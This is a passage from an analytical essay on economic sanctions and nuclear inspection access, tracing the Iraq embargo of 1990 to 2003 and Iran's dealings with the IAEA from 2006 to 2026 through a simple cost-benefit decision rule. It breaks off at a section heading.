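Governments may have changed their laws even if the financial harm was small, because they acted on the loss they expected. S in the rule given earlier is likewise the target's own estimate of its losses from sanctions. A sender can therefore gain access by threatening sanctions that would do little damage, as long as the target believes the threat and has something to protect. North Korea and Iran had already lost most of their access to international banking through other sanctions, so FATF's countermeasures could add little. The Tribune's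 *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reported that in October 2026 FATF was still calling on Iran to make terrorist financing a crime in line with FATF standards.

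## Trade embargoes: Iraq from 1990 to 2003

From August 1990 to May 2003, the Security Council tried to cut off nearly all of Iraq's trade, and for most of that time it required Iraq to disarm under inspection before it would end the embargo. Historians know unusually well how Iraq's government reasoned, because American forces later captured its files and questioned its leaders.

### The embargo and the terms for ending it

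Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 661 by thirteen votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. Every state had to stop buying Iraqi goods, selling to Iraq and sending it money. The exceptions were medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. Iraq was easy to blockade because its income came from oil, which left through a few pipelines and ports, and because it imported roughly 70 per cent of its food (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*). Even so, Iraq stayed in Kuwait until an American-led army drove it out in early 1991.

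Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, gave the embargo a new purpose. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest.

The resolution set separate tests for lifting the two halves of the embargo. Under paragraph 22, other countries could buy Iraqi oil again once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Under paragraph 21, the ban on selling to Iraq depended on the government's "policies and practices", including whether it obeyed all the other resolutions, which covered the border with Kuwait, missing prisoners, compensation and terrorism. Cortright and Lopez (1999), in *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq*, counted eight criteria in all. Lifting either half required a vote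 of the Council, so the United States could use its veto to keep the embargo in place, whatever the inspectors reported.

### What the inspectors destroyed, and how they lost access

In its first declarations, Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons programme or any biological weapons. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots as IAEA inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium. That summer the government secretly destroyed its undeclared weapons with no inspectors present and without keeping full records.

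UNSCOM's inspectors still supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. They also installed cameras and sensors in factories that could have gone back to weapons work.

UNSCOM's best investigation was of al-Hakam, a plant that Iraq said made animal feed. Inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the medium used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents for weapons. After Hussein Kamil defected the next month, it also admitted filling bombs and warheads with them. UNSCOM had al-Hakam demolished in 1996.

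The dispute then moved to sites connected with Saddam's security. In October 1997 Iraq ordered the American inspectors out. Russia negotiated their return within weeks, and in February 1998 Kofi Annan agreed with Saddam that diplomats would accompany inspectors into eight presidential compounds. Iraq stopped cooperating again that August. It backed down in November, when American bombers were already in the air.

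Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, withdrew the inspectors from Iraq in 1998, although people often say that Iraq expelled them. On 15 December he reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, and his staff left the next day, hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing. The attack was a punishment for limiting the inspectors' access, but afterwards Iraq refused to let them back at all.

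### The cheater's dilemma

By then Iraq had been without usable stocks of these weapons for years. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports the findings Charles Duelfer, head of the Iraq Survey Group, gave the Senate in 2004. His American-led team had searched the country after the invasion and concluded that Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war. Yet Iraq had continued to behave as if it had something to hide.

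Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders could not find a safe amount to reveal. The sanctions would stay if they kept denying everything, but disclosing more would prove that they had lied before, which would also make relief less likely.

A true confession can backfire, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the Council thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Iraq still has weapons. Under pressure, a government still hiding weapons would release a new batch of documents six times in ten. A government with none left would do so only twice in ten, because it would probably have handed everything over already. When the documents arrive, the Council should therefore raise its estimate to 75 per cent, even if every page is genuine. Iraq had made its position worse by destroying weapons in secret, because it could no longer show inspectors either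 the weapons or complete records of their destruction.

The leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the people who carry out an order know more than the person who gave it and want different things. The Belfer Center's seminar summary *Cheater's Dilemma* reports that Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but officials kept acting as if they were hiding something. They may have feared that producing files they had sworn did not exist would get them in trouble with the inspectors and in worse trouble with Saddam.

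The Iraq Survey Group concluded in the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that Saddam wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons afterwards. The evidence for that intention is fairly thin. A passage in Emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009) shows that the team found no formal written plan and no group of planners. It relied on what his lieutenants had understood from their long association with him and a few firm remarks. Still, Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iran and the Kurds, and he probably kept some interest in them.

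American policy gave Iraq another reason to doubt that disclosing its weapons programs would end the sanctions. In May 1991, a month after the Council adopted Resolution 687, President George H. W. Bush said he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam remained in power. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said in March 1997 that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift them once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. That November, President Clinton said they would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". Paragraph 22 of the resolution promised relief from sanctions once Iraq met those obligations, but the United States could veto the Council's decision to grant it.

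Both problems reduced r, the decision rule's term for the target's estimate of how likely opening up was to end the sanctions, but they call for different remedies. An amnesty for old violations would ease the cheater's dilemma, because a target could then confess without losing sanctions relief. It would not help with a target that expects the sanctions to last until its government falls. To change that expectation in Iraq, the United States would have had to commit to lifting the sanctions while Saddam was still in office, which no president was willing to do.

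### Oil for food, and how Iraq stole from it

Resolution 986 of April 1995 allowed Iraq to sell limited amounts of oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods. Iraq delayed for more than a year over the terms, and the first oil left in December 1996. Buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled, and the UN paid the suppliers from it. Part of the money went to victims of the invasion of Kuwait, and a small share went to the inspectors. The Council raised the limit on sales in 1998 and removed it at the end of 1999.

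To get Iraq's agreement, the UN let it choose who bought its oil and who sold it goods. Iraq charged both groups for being chosen. For example, a supplier selling trucks worth $10 million would write a contract for $11 million. The UN account paid the full price, and the supplier sent the extra million to the Iraqi government as a fee for "after-sales service". From 2000 Iraq also demanded a secret surcharge on each barrel of oil.

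An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported in 2005 that Iraq had collected about $1.55 billion in kickbacks on goods, paid by more than 2,200 companies, and $229 million in oil surcharges. Iraq made far more, about $11 billion, by smuggling oil outside the programme. Much of that oil went to Jordan and Turkey, and the US government knew about this trade and tolerated it because both countries were allies.

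The scandal was therefore mostly about trade outside the oil-for-food programme. In *'Oil for Food' Worked*, a defence of the programme, Dobbins (2004) points out that the stolen money belonged to Iraq, not to the United States or the UN, and that some of it should have bought food and medicine for Iraqis. He argues that the programme still did its two jobs, feeding the population and keeping Saddam from rebuilding his forces.

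By 2000, however, Iraq was evading the embargo on a large scale. Syria became the main route for illicit imports from late that year, as The Washington Times (2004) reported from the Survey Group's findings, and Iraqi intelligence used front companies for prohibited arms deals worth $1.2 billion. This means that p in the rule, the share of the loss that survives evasion, was falling. Saddam could reasonably expect to outlast the sanctions without admitting inspectors.

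### The inspectors return

The Council had tried to offer Iraq better terms in Resolution 1284 of December 1999, which replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and promised to suspend the sanctions if Iraq cooperated for 120 days. Iraq rejected the offer. China, France and Russia had abstained from the vote, the Council would have to renew the suspension every 120 days, and Iraq was already earning cash from smuggling.

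The threat of invasion persuaded Iraq to admit inspectors. According to Duelfer, as reported by The Independent, Saddam did not grasp how much the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed his position until President George W. Bush named Iraq as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. On 16 September 2002, four days after Bush demanded action at the UN, Iraq agreed to admit inspectors without conditions. Tighter sanctions cannot explain Iraq's decision, because the Security Council had loosened the controls on civilian imports in May.

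The rule needs another term to cover the threat of invasion. Let M be the loss from an invasion and q the amount by which admitting inspectors reduces its probability. Opening up is then the better choice when

p × r × S + q × M > C

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that r is zero, C is 4 and M is 100. The sanctions then contribute nothing, but letting inspectors in is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of invasion by more than four percentage points.

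The Council's Resolution 1441 of November 2002 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" and gave UNMOVIC the right to inspect any site immediately, including the palaces. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, had demanded access to the two North Korean sites in 1993. His teams carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no active weapons programmes. They also found that the al-Samoud 2 missile could fly further than 150 kilometres, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under supervision. The inspectors left on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began two days later.

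So the threat of force got inspectors their widest access of the period, but that access did not prevent the war. A future target that remembers this will put q much closer to zero.

### Did the sanctions work?

Some scholars concluded from Iraq's empty arsenals that the embargo had succeeded. Lopez and Cortright (2004) argued that containment had helped destroy Saddam's war machine and his capacity to produce banned weapons. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Iraqi sanctions worked, Kroc scholars report in Foreign Affairs*, they credited sanctions with four results: Iraq accepted inspections and monitoring, made political concessions such as recognising the border with Kuwait, could not rebuild its defences, and could not import vital materials for weapons.

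The last two results are the most convincing. Iraq had the world's second-largest known oil reserves but for years could not freely spend what it earned from them. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, made the same case in an article reproduced by CASI, a British campaign against the sanctions. He argued that the sanctions were meant to stop Iraq from threatening the region, and that in that sense they had worked. They constrained Iraq for about a decade.

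The embargo was only partly responsible for Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. Iraq accepted the first inspectors in April 1991 as a condition of the ceasefire after it lost the Gulf War. The hope of selling oil again seems to have persuaded it to accept long-term monitoring in 1993. But the embargo was still in force when Iraq shut the inspectors out in 1998, and they returned only under the threat of military force.

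Inspectors contributed a good deal to the destruction of Iraq's weapons. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*, Saddam got rid of his stockpiles because he feared that inspectors would find them. Sanctions gave him a reason to fear being caught, but without inspectors he would have had no reason to destroy weapons he could hide. The embargo also left Iraq with much less money to resist inspection.

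The claim that sanctions worked has drawn criticism from opposite sides. The Heritage Foundation's *The Real News in the Duelfer Report* stresses that Saddam kept the intention and the capacity to restart weapons production once sanctions had broken down, as they were already doing. On this view, sanctions only postponed a problem that the war ended. However, inspectors were working in Iraq again by the end of 2002, and long-term monitoring was designed to guard against renewed production.

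Critics on the left object to the suffering the embargo caused. *Were Sanctions Worth the Price?* in *In These Times* notes that the embargo had few supporters left by the end of the 1990s and became popular only when the alternative was war. Lopez and Cortright had called for its suspension in 1999, because the harm to Iraqis and to the UN far outweighed what it was still achieving. This is consistent with their later article, since most of the disarmament came early, while the suffering continued for as long as the embargo did.

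### The disputed child deaths

The number of people the embargo killed is harder to determine than it seemed in the 1990s. The most famous estimates came from surveys of mothers, and Dyson and Cetorelli describe how these surveys went wrong.

In late 1991 a team of foreign researchers made the first national estimate of child mortality. They put deaths of children under five at 43 per thousand births before the war and 128 in the first eight months of 1991, a period that included bombing, two uprisings and mass flight. In 1995 a small survey in Baghdad, using field staff from Saddam's government, suggested a rise from 33 to about 245. Its organisers estimated that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. Interviewers later returned to the same women with foreign supervisors and could not confirm many of the deaths, some of which had been stillbirths or miscarriages, but few people noticed the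 correction.

The 1999 survey by Unicef, the UN children's agency, was widely believed and looked much more rigorous than the earlier one. Unicef interviewed women in about 24,000 households in the centre and south of Iraq, again with government field staff. The results put child mortality there at 59 per thousand in 1990, 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998. Unicef's director said that half a million fewer children would have died if the progress of the 1980s had continued. An independent panel checked the methods and found no problem.

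After the invasion, researchers could check the answers. Women in these surveys give the dates of all their births and of any child's death, so a survey in 2004 can measure mortality in 1994. Three large surveys, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, put the child mortality rate in the late 1990s at around 40 per thousand, with only a slight rise in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted, either during the interviews or when clerks entered the results.

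Their case is strong, because three surveys under different governments agree with one another and not with the earlier one. Mothers sometimes forget or leave out deaths. The 2004 team suspected this had happened and interviewed every household again, but the rate stayed low. GICJ, a Geneva human rights group, rejects the correction in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime* and says that Iraqis held funeral processions for children almost daily. That could be true at either death rate in a country of more than 20 million people.

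Both sides had used the false figures. Opponents of the embargo cited them to demand its end, and in 2010 Tony Blair told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 to 40 per 1,000 since the invasion. People had also compared the centre and south, which the government controlled, with the self-governing Kurdish north, where mortality seemed to fall under the same embargo. They concluded that Saddam, not the sanctions, was killing children. If the figures for the centre and south were invented, that comparison fails too.

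The embargo may have harmed Iraqi children even if it did not kill half a million of them. Child mortality might have fallen in the 1990s without it, as it did in neighbouring countries, and children can suffer badly without dying. *Iraq Is Moving Forward to Achieve Global Targets in Nutrition* gives survey results showing that 32 per cent of young children were stunted in 1996, compared with 21 per cent in 2006. The 1996 figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from Saddam's time. According to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*, the Health Ministry estimated in 2003 that its funds had fallen by 90 per cent during the 1990s, but income per person had already fallen by 57 per cent during the war with Iran, before the embargo. No one has cleanly separated the effects of the sanctions from those of two wars and Saddam's rule.

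### A worldwide estimate of deaths from sanctions

Researchers have since tried to measure the effect across many countries. This is difficult because governments impose sanctions on countries already in trouble, where death rates might have risen anyway. Rodríguez (2023), in *Estimating causal effects of sanctions impacts*, recommends using both international comparisons and studies of single countries, since each method has its own pitfalls.

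The best-known comparison is *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025). It covers 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 and compares death rates in the same country with and without sanctions, allowing for income, schooling, war and other factors. It gives more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. The study found that infant mortality had not been rising unusually before economic sanctions began, but was about 6 per cent higher in the first three years of sanctions and about 10 per cent higher after seven.

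Their last test used votes in the UN General Assembly. Countries that vote differently from the United States and Europe are more likely to face sanctions from them, but their votes should not by themselves make children ill. If those countries also have higher death rates, sanctions are a plausible cause.

The researchers estimated that sanctions imposed by the United States or the EU without the UN caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (range roughly 368,000 to 761,000), or 3.6 per cent of all deaths in the countries concerned. They found no statistically significant effect for UN sanctions, but warn that a large effect could still exist.

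The voting test is the part most open to doubt. A government that opposes the West at the UN may also run its economy badly, and then the votes would predict deaths for reasons unrelated to sanctions. The researchers acknowledge this and report that their main result holds in most versions that control for economic policy. They also declare that the Center for Economic and Policy Research funded the work, and that Rodríguez directs a non-profit called Oil for Venezuela and has been an expert witness in cases about that country, which is under American sanctions. These interests are a reason to want an independent replication, and the data are public.

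Iran does not fit the pattern easily. In *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, a letter to the same journal, Majdzadeh (2026) observes that Iran has had some of the longest and heaviest sanctions anywhere, yet its life expectancy shows no clear break when they changed. He also cites an earlier study by Gutmann and colleagues, which found that UN sanctions shorten lives by 1.2 to 1.4 years on average, whereas the 2025 study found no clear effect from them. The disagreement matters for Iraq because its embargo came from the UN. However, an average over UN sanctions is a poor guide to the effect of Iraq's embargo, because most other UN sanctions were far narrower.

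The half-million estimate is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would make the harm trivial. Majdzadeh thinks sanctions still hurt Iran, where patients faced shortages, higher prices and interrupted treatment. He wants health agencies to track these problems directly, because if they wait until sanctions change a country's life expectancy, they will have started too late.

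## Sanctions relief in exchange for inspection: Iran from 2006 to 2026

Unlike Iraq, which never received the relief that Resolution 687 had offered, Iran received sanctions relief for a little over two years in return for giving inspectors wider access than its treaties required.

The dispute is about enrichment, in which centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb needs about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, covers the nuclear material and plants that Iran has to declare. The Additional Protocol, a supplement that Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified, lets inspectors visit other places and see more information.

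| Date | Change in sanctions | Change in inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | IAEA Board reports Iran to the Security Council | Iran stops applying the Additional Protocol |
| March 2007 | Second round of UN sanctions | Iran stops giving early notice of new plants |
| 2010–12 | Fourth UN round, then American and European oil and banking sanctions | Routine inspections continue, with no wider access |
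| January 2014 | Limited relief under an interim deal | Daily visits to enrichment plants |
| January 2016 | UN, EU and many American sanctions lifted | Protocol applied again, with extra monitoring |
| May 2018 | United States starts restoring its sanctions | No reduction until 2021 |
| February 2021 | American sanctions still in force | Iran ends the protocol and the extra monitoring |
| June 2025 | No change, but Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites | Inspectors leave |
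| September–November 2025 | UN sanctions return | Visits to undamaged sites under the Cairo agreement, which Iran then ends |
| February 2026 | War begins | Inspections stop, and resume in June only at Bushehr |
| September 2026 | Board reports Iran to the Council again, without new UN sanctions | Still only Bushehr |

### More sanctions and more centrifuges

Exiled opponents of the government revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003, while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. After those talks failed, the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and Iran stopped applying the protocol that month.

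In July 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran refused, and between December 2006 and June 2010 the Council adopted four rounds of sanctions. They banned nuclear and missile supplies, froze the assets of listed people and firms, and eventually stopped sales of most heavy weapons, but did not restrict Iran's oil trade. Days after the second round, Iran told the IAEA that it would no longer report new plants as soon as it decided to build them. It went back to an older rule, under which a government need only report a plant about six months before nuclear material arrives. In September 2009 the public learned of Fordow, an enrichment plant Iran had been building inside a mountain.

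The United States and the EU, rather than the UN, imposed the sanctions that hurt Iran most. Under an American law of December 2011, a foreign bank that handled oil payments to Iran's central bank could lose its correspondent accounts in the United States. A country could get its banks exempted by significantly cutting its purchases of Iranian oil, but it had to keep cutting to renew the exemption every 180 days. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012, and SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, had by then disconnected many Iranian banks. From early 2013, the countries still buying Iranian oil had to keep their payments in local accounts, and Iran could spend the money mainly on those countries' goods.

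Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than a million in 2013. Its economy shrank by roughly 7 per cent in the year from March 2012, though mismanagement was partly to blame.

The nuclear programme grew throughout the seven years of sanctions. Iran was running a single chain of 164 centrifuges in the spring of 2006. It had installed more than 8,000 by mid-2010 and about 19,000 by late 2013, roughly half of them enriching uranium. The supply bans probably delayed its more advanced centrifuges, which needed carbon fibre and special steel that were hard to buy abroad. But the sanctions had not widened inspectors' access, and Iran had twice reduced it in response to a step by the Board or the Council. Inspectors kept visiting Natanz under the ordinary safeguards agreement, which is how outsiders could count the centrifuges.

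### What each side gave in 2015

Under an interim deal, from January 2014 Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent, the highest level it had reached by then, and let inspectors into Natanz and Fordow every day. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its own oil money in instalments, some of which depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was diluting its 20 per cent uranium. Either side could therefore stop early without losing much.

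Iran and the six powers concluded the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, to run only about 5,000 centrifuges, and to apply the Additional Protocol again. The IAEA would monitor centrifuge workshops for 20 years and uranium mines and mills for 25, so that Iran could not easily supply a secret plant.

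The agreement had its own procedure for refusals. If Iran objected to a visit to a suspected site, it had 14 days to settle the matter with the agency. A commission of the eight parties (Iran, the six powers and the EU) then had seven days to decide, and Iran had three more to comply. Five votes were enough, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. Critics said that 24 days would let Iran clean up a site. This concern was fair for small experiments with ordinary equipment, but less so for work with uranium, which leaves traces that are very hard to remove.

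The parties also had to decide how to deal with Iran's past nuclear work. The Security Council resolution endorsing the agreement (reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) supported a "Roadmap" for Iran and the IAEA to resolve the outstanding questions. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on weapons-related work before the end of 2003. The agency's Board closed the matter without penalizing Iran. This was close to the amnesty that Iraq had lacked, but it covered only what was then known. In 2018 Israel stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents, and inspectors later found uranium at places that Iran had never declared.

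The EU and the United States prepared the legal texts for sanctions relief in October 2015 but did not bring them into effect until inspectors had verified Iran's nuclear cutbacks. Iran removed two thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January 2016, and the main sanctions on Iran's oil and banks ended the same day. Iran regained the use of tens of billions of dollars held abroad, and its oil exports soon passed 2 million barrels a day. The general American embargo stayed in place, along with sanctions over terrorism and human rights.

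The deal was easier to enforce against Iran than against the United States. The other parties could use snapback if Iran broke its promises, but Iran could only complain or start enriching again if the United States broke its own. American relief rested largely on waivers that the president had to keep renewing, so each new president could end it.

### Why Iran agreed

Supporters of sanctions point to the timing. Iran began to bargain seriously after its oil exports had halved, and Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to get the sanctions eased. Iran also negotiated hard over which sanctions would end and when, and it would hardly have done so if they had not mattered.

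A second explanation is Rouhani. He had accepted the Additional Protocol and a pause in enrichment as chief negotiator from 2003 to 2005, and he reached an interim deal within four months of taking office as president. But American and Iranian officials had met secretly in Oman in July 2012 and March 2013, when Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was still president. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had permitted those meetings and stayed in charge throughout. Rouhani probably made the talks faster and more competent, but he did not start them.

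The third is that the United States changed its demand. For years it had insisted that Iran give up enrichment entirely, but at the Oman meeting in March 2013 American officials indicated that they might accept a limited programme under close inspection. Iran had proposed something similar in March 2005, before the UN had imposed any sanctions. It offered to start with 3,000 centrifuges, apply the protocol and let inspectors stay at its plants continuously. Nobody tested that offer, and it would have let Iran expand later, so it does not prove that a deal was available. But Iran never agreed to give up enrichment permanently at any level of sanctions, which is strong evidence that the American concession was necessary.

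Sanctions best explain why Iran accepted such tight limits in 2015, when it had far more centrifuges to bargain with than in 2005. They also gave the United States something to offer. In the earlier rule, the oil and banking measures raised S, the loss from sanctions, and a detailed schedule of relief raised r, Iran's estimate of how likely opening up was to end them. Letting Iran keep some centrifuges reduced what it had to give up. If the United States had held to its old demand, Iran would probably have responded to the same sanctions by building more centrifuges.

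### The United States leaves

President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018, while the IAEA was regularly reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. By late 2019 Iran's oil exports had fallen below half a million barrels a day, by most estimates. European governments opposed the withdrawal and set up a company to handle trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods.

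Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal, then exceeded them in stages, beginning with the size of its stockpile. It waited longer to restrict the inspectors' access. In December 2020, days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, which Iran blamed on Israel, parliament passed a law ordering the government to end the extra access under the Additional Protocol unless oil and banking relief resumed within two months. The relief did not resume, and Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, 33 months after the withdrawal.

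The agency could still visit the enrichment plants, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that inspectors have been unable to check centrifuge production since that month, so the agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a level from which it takes relatively little further work to reach weapons grade.

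Criticism from the Board made Iran less cooperative. Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras after a resolution in June 2022. When the Board censured it again in November 2024, Iran announced that it would expand its programme, according to a joint statement by the four Western powers (U.S. State Department, 2024).

### Bombing, Cairo and snapback

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over the undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff for their safety by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency replied that no state may suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

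The Cairo agreement of 9 September set out how inspections would resume at all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Iran promised a report on the damaged sites and the uranium in them. Inspectors returned to undamaged facilities, as PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported, but never received the promised report or entered a bombed site.

The return of UN sanctions on 28 September undermined the Cairo agreement, which Iranian officials had warned would lapse if that happened. Iran did not formally end it until 20 November, in response to another Board resolution, passed that day, demanding full cooperation. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* gives the vote as 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions.

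Even then, Iran did not shut inspectors out completely. The IAEA (2025) had said on 19 November that its inspectors had visited many of the unaffected facilities. By late February 2026, they had visited all of them at least once except an unfinished power plant, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. This suggests that some visits continued after the agreement had ended.

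Snapback had a limited effect on trade. The rial fell to record lows within days, and the EU restored its own oil and banking sanctions. But the EU was buying almost no Iranian oil by then, and the UN measures did not ban oil purchases. Most of Iran's oil exports went to China, which rejected snapback. Chinese refiners were already ignoring American sanctions. The war that followed makes it almost impossible to measure any longer-term effect.

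When the E3 restored UN sanctions through snapback, they also revived the UN's demand that Iran suspend all enrichment. Iran had rejected that demand from 2006 until the 2015 agreement replaced it with limits on enrichment.

### War, and a deal that paid first

In early February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the complex. Iran answered that the complex had been illegally attacked and that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, attended indirect American–Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing Khamenei, and inspections stopped throughout Iran.

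The IAEA's June report describes new damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June. They had no access to any other declared facility, including the undamaged ones they had visited over the winter.

A ceasefire in April led to a 14-point memorandum between the United States and Iran in June. According to i24NEWS's *US releases 14-point US-Iran MoU for the first time*, Washington promised immediate waivers for Iranian oil exports and related banking. It would end all other sanctions on a schedule to be agreed in a final deal within 60 days. Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on its own soil under IAEA supervision, by a method still to be negotiated. Until then it would leave its nuclear programme unchanged.

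*US releases official agreement with Iran*, by Treene, Liptak and Salem, reported that an American official described the arrangement as a "dial" that would increase relief as Iran's behaviour improved. The sequence did not fit that description very well. In 2016 inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps before the main relief began, whereas the memorandum promised oil waivers on signature and left inspection for later. In return for this early relief, Iran mainly had to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route it had blocked during the war.

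The two sides immediately disagreed about access. On 22 June an Iranian spokesman denied any new commitment to inspectors, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026). Two days later Grossi said inspections would go ahead and he was working out the details, Reuters reported in *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The inspections of the enrichment sites never took place. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final deal.

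### The second referral

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board had put off this step three times since finding Iran in non-compliance. In a statement published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western powers said they had waited to give Iran more chances to cooperate.

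The 2006 referral had led to sanctions because Russia and China were then willing to vote for them. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the new referral "an exercise in futility" because both countries would now block any action. The Western powers also had little left to request because, in their view, the earlier UN sanctions were already back in force. They could still argue that ignoring the breach would weaken safeguards elsewhere.

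Iran did not immediately carry out a threat to retaliate. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 24 September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month. Bushehr is the easiest site for Iran to open, because it runs on Russian fuel and has no part in enrichment.

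### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency calculated the rest from operating records. By the agency's yardstick, this would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran has checked the uranium since the bombing began. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency has also never learned the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, near Isfahan, which its inspectors were about to visit when the attacks began.

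In November 2026 the agency seemed more willing to compromise on the pace of inspections than on the duty to allow them. According to Hürriyet Daily News, its report of 13 November suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections. Two days later Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's conditions. These included sanctions relief and the release of frozen assets, according to AFP's *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*. Gharibabadi suspected that the inspectors really wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked.

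At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confused cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Both claims can be true, because inspectors may be able to enter the sites safely while Iran has reason to fear how others will use what they find.

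Iran has since added a condition. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, reported that Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the agency could not demand inspections until it condemned the attacks. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported that on 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks were still possible and could be based on the June memorandum. It also quoted an Iranian naval commander as saying that the strait was still closed and that Iran would break the American blockade.

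### What closed the sites

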